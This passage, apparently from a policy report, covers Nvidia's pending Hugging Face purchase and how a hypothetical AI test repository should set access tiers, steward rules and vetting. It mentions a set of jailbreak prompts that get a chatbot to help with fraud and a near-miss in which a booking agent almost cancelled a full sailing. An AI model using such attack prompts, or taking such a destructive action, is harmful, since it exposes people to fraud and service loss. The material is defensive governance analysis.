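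Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in the company's announcement that Hugging Face would remain open to everyone's models, keep supporting rival chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's computing. In a filing with the US financial regulator, Nvidia committed to keep the platform open "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices", to let people upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and to support other companies' chips. The promise not to require Nvidia's computing appears only in the announcement, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on a small site that tracks corporate promises. International Business Times' account of the filing doesn't mention it either.

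Misleading investors in such a filing is illegal, but the filing is not a contract with a university that keeps its dataset on Hugging Face. If Nvidia meant what it wrote in September and changed its mind two years later, the university would probably have no claim. Nvidia also warned in the filing that government restrictions could affect the platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*.

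Nvidia could favour itself without breaking any of its promises. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) relays a warning from social media users that models on the platform might run fastest on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest over shared evaluations, because it has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face and would own the platform that hosts tests of those models and their rivals. It could also learn from usage figures which models and datasets are becoming popular before anyone else does.

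The companies reply that neutrality is good business. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive quoted in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, argues that more developers will join only if they trust the platform and can run their models anywhere. This gives Nvidia a good reason to behave well while it is trying to attract users, but that reason may weaken if users later have no comparable alternative.

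Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants to run an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, according to the German broadcaster DW. He and his co-founders are staying, but Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face gave no details of the deal's status or any talks with Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive.

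Nvidia had not completed its purchase of Hugging Face by mid-November and expects to do so in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry may lead to nothing, but a competition authority could make the promise binding as a condition of approval.

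Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) describes a recent example. In October the Federal Trade Commission proposed to let the advertising group Publicis buy the data company LiveRamp under an order that restricts its conduct afterwards. The government can sue a company that breaks such an order. An order for Hugging Face could protect the right to upload and require equal treatment of rival chips. Until such protections exist, a steward that relies on Hugging Face should keep a second copy of its data with another host.

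### Four access tiers

Whoever runs the Ferry Test Library, it will hold some items that anyone may see and others that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. An access tier is a level of permission that fixes who may see or run a given item. Four are enough for most purposes:

- Public: anyone can read, download and run the item.
- Registered: anyone can have it after confirming an email address and accepting terms of use. The steward can then warn users about a fault and suspend those who break the terms.
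- Vetted: the steward checks who the applicants are, what they want to do and how they will protect the item, then gives them access for a limited time.
- Sealed: the steward runs the test and releases only results.

Registration won't stop a determined attacker, who can invent a name. Vetting does more, but it can't keep a secret indefinitely. If each person with access has a chance q of leaking an item in any year, the chance that at least one of n people leaks it within t years is

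1 − (1 − q)^(nt).

If each of 20 people independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking an item, the chance of a leak is about 5% over three months but 63% over five years. Sharing with vetted people therefore suits an item that will soon stop being dangerous, such as an attack that a developer is about to block. An item that will stay dangerous for decades should be sealed or shown to very few people.

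### Choosing a tier

Four questions should settle most cases:

- How much harm could somebody do with the item?
- Does a repair exist, and have users received it?
- Is the item already public? If it is, restricting one more copy achieves little, unless the repository's copy is much easier to use than the scattered originals.
- How much of its value depends on secrecy? A test may stop measuring anything if models train on it, and a company may refuse to report at all unless the report stays confidential.

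The steward should ask these questions separately about each part of an item. For example, it can publish a test's code but seal the test questions. The table applies the steward's questions to four invented items.

| | General-knowledge test | Attack set against a current model | Hazardous-biology test | Company's near-miss report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1,000 new questions on history and law | 150 prompts that get a chatbot to help with fraud | Questions and answers on dangerous pathogens | How a booking agent almost cancelled a full sailing |
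| Harm from misuse | Almost none | Moderate | Possibly mass deaths | Low after the repair |
| Repair | Not needed | In progress | Impossible | Finished in two weeks |
| Already public | No | No | Only in fragments | No |
| Value that depends on secrecy | High | High until the repair | High | High, because the company would not report otherwise |
| First tier | 100 questions public, 900 sealed | Vetted | Sealed | Vetted, without names |
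| When it could open | Public when a replacement test is ready | Registered 30 days after a retest confirms the repair; public when the model is withdrawn | No fixed date; outside experts review it yearly | Public summary 90 days after the repair; full report if the company agrees |

The general-knowledge test is harmless, so the steward can publish the sealed questions as soon as a replacement exists. If the questions had come from a public quiz website, the steward could publish them all immediately, because they might already be in models' training data.

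Deciding when the repair is finished is the hardest part of assigning the attack set to an access tier. Heldt and colleagues' results suggest that the retest should include variations on the original prompts. The developer could also delay publication for years by not declaring the repair complete, so the steward should set a date, perhaps 45 days after the report, to reconsider the tier whether or not the repair is finished. If the model's weights are public, the steward should decide without waiting for a repair. Before it decides, it can publish a summary without the prompts.

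Even the results of the biology test need some care, because a precise ranking of models by their knowledge of dangerous pathogens would show an attacker which one to use. The steward could give full scores to developers and regulators and tell the public only whether each model had crossed a threshold. An outside biologist should still visit the steward's premises to check the questions for errors.

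Researchers can also write a less dangerous substitute for public use. WMDP, a benchmark published in 2024, tests weapons-related knowledge with the most sensitive questions removed. A high score on such a test is weaker evidence that a model could help with an attack, but any university can run the test.

Removing names from the near-miss report may not be enough to hide the company's identity. The steward may also have to remove the route and the date, and hold back the summary until there are several similar cases to combine. McGregor notes that companies already collect user complaints, bug reports and records of model flaws without calling them incidents or harm. A company may be more willing to share those than a document titled "near miss", though a court could still ask for them.

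### Rules for the steward

Suppose Harbourside provides 40% of the Ferry Test Library's income and asks it to delete Duarte's report. The library needs to already have rules for handling such requests, because any rule it writes afterwards will look like either a favour to Harbourside or a punishment.

One named editor could decide on ordinary items, but two people, one of them an outside expert, should have to agree on anything vetted or sealed. Donors should have no vote. Every decision should come with written reasons and an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that conclusions from audits of AI companies lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop being true. If a decision on a biology test expired, the test would stay sealed until the editors decided again.

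To deal with conflicts of interest, the library should publish its donors' names and how much each gave. An editor who recently worked for Harbourside should take no part in decisions about it. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The library could adopt one too, though a very strict version would exclude many of the people who understand the systems.

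Harbourside should be able to correct mistakes. The library could send Harbourside the factual part of an entry ten days before publication and fix any errors, without giving it a veto. If a published entry changes, readers should be able to see what changed and when.

Anyone affected by a decision should be able to appeal to people who had no part in it, and get an answer by a fixed date. That includes companies, contributors whose tests the repository rejected, and researchers it refused access. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. A separate overseer would be excessive for a repository with three employees, but several small repositories could share an appeals panel.

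The library should also record who opens each restricted item and have an outsider check a sample of the records every year. It can trace a leaked file to its recipient by giving each vetted user a slightly different copy. The access records are sensitive because they show which companies' flaws a researcher is studying, so the library should delete them once it no longer needs them.

Editors should be able to remove an item for legal reasons, such as personal data or stolen copyrighted text, or because it poses a danger they overlooked. In an emergency, one editor should be able to hide an item immediately and have others review the decision within a few days. A notice should replace the item and give the reason, unless stating it would reveal the danger. Harbourside's embarrassment would not justify removing Duarte's report.

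### Who gets through vetting

Vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions in rich countries. A steward that wants to reduce its own risk will ask for a university email address, a signed contract, previous publications and a secure office. A researcher at a large American university has all of these, while an equally honest one at a small college in Kenya may have none. The people who pass then publish more, which makes it easier for them to pass next time.

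Requiring an affiliation is useful because an employer can discipline a researcher who leaks something, and the steward can hold the employer to a contract. But an affiliation is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose 150 people apply from well-known institutions and 50 from elsewhere, and that 1% of the first group and 2% of the second would misuse the material. On average, rejecting the second group would keep out one dishonest person and 49 honest ones, and the 150 people admitted would still include one or two dishonest ones.

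A steward could instead judge the applicant and the project. A newcomer might start with access to a few of the less sensitive items and get access to more after six months without problems. References from existing users would help some applicants without a famous employer, but would also favour people who already know those users.

Local partners may judge applicants better than a distant office can. Kenya's AI safety institute, which took part in the joint testing exercise, could vet researchers in its region. But a government partner might refuse its critics, so applicants should also be able to apply directly to the steward. If the steward is American, US sanctions may prevent it from serving some countries.

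The sealed tier could reduce the inequality, because users don't need a secure office or permission to see the questions. A researcher in Nairobi could name a model and get its results on the same test that a researcher at Stanford would use. Somebody still has to pay for the run, and the researcher can't inspect what the model did. The steward could give researchers with little money a yearly allowance of free runs, though agent tests would use it up quickly.

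The steward should also publish how many applicants it accepts and refuses, by country and type of institution, with the average waiting time. A low acceptance rate for one region would give the appeals panel a reason to check for bias, though it wouldn't prove it. Making items public on schedule would help even more people, since nobody would need vetting to use them.
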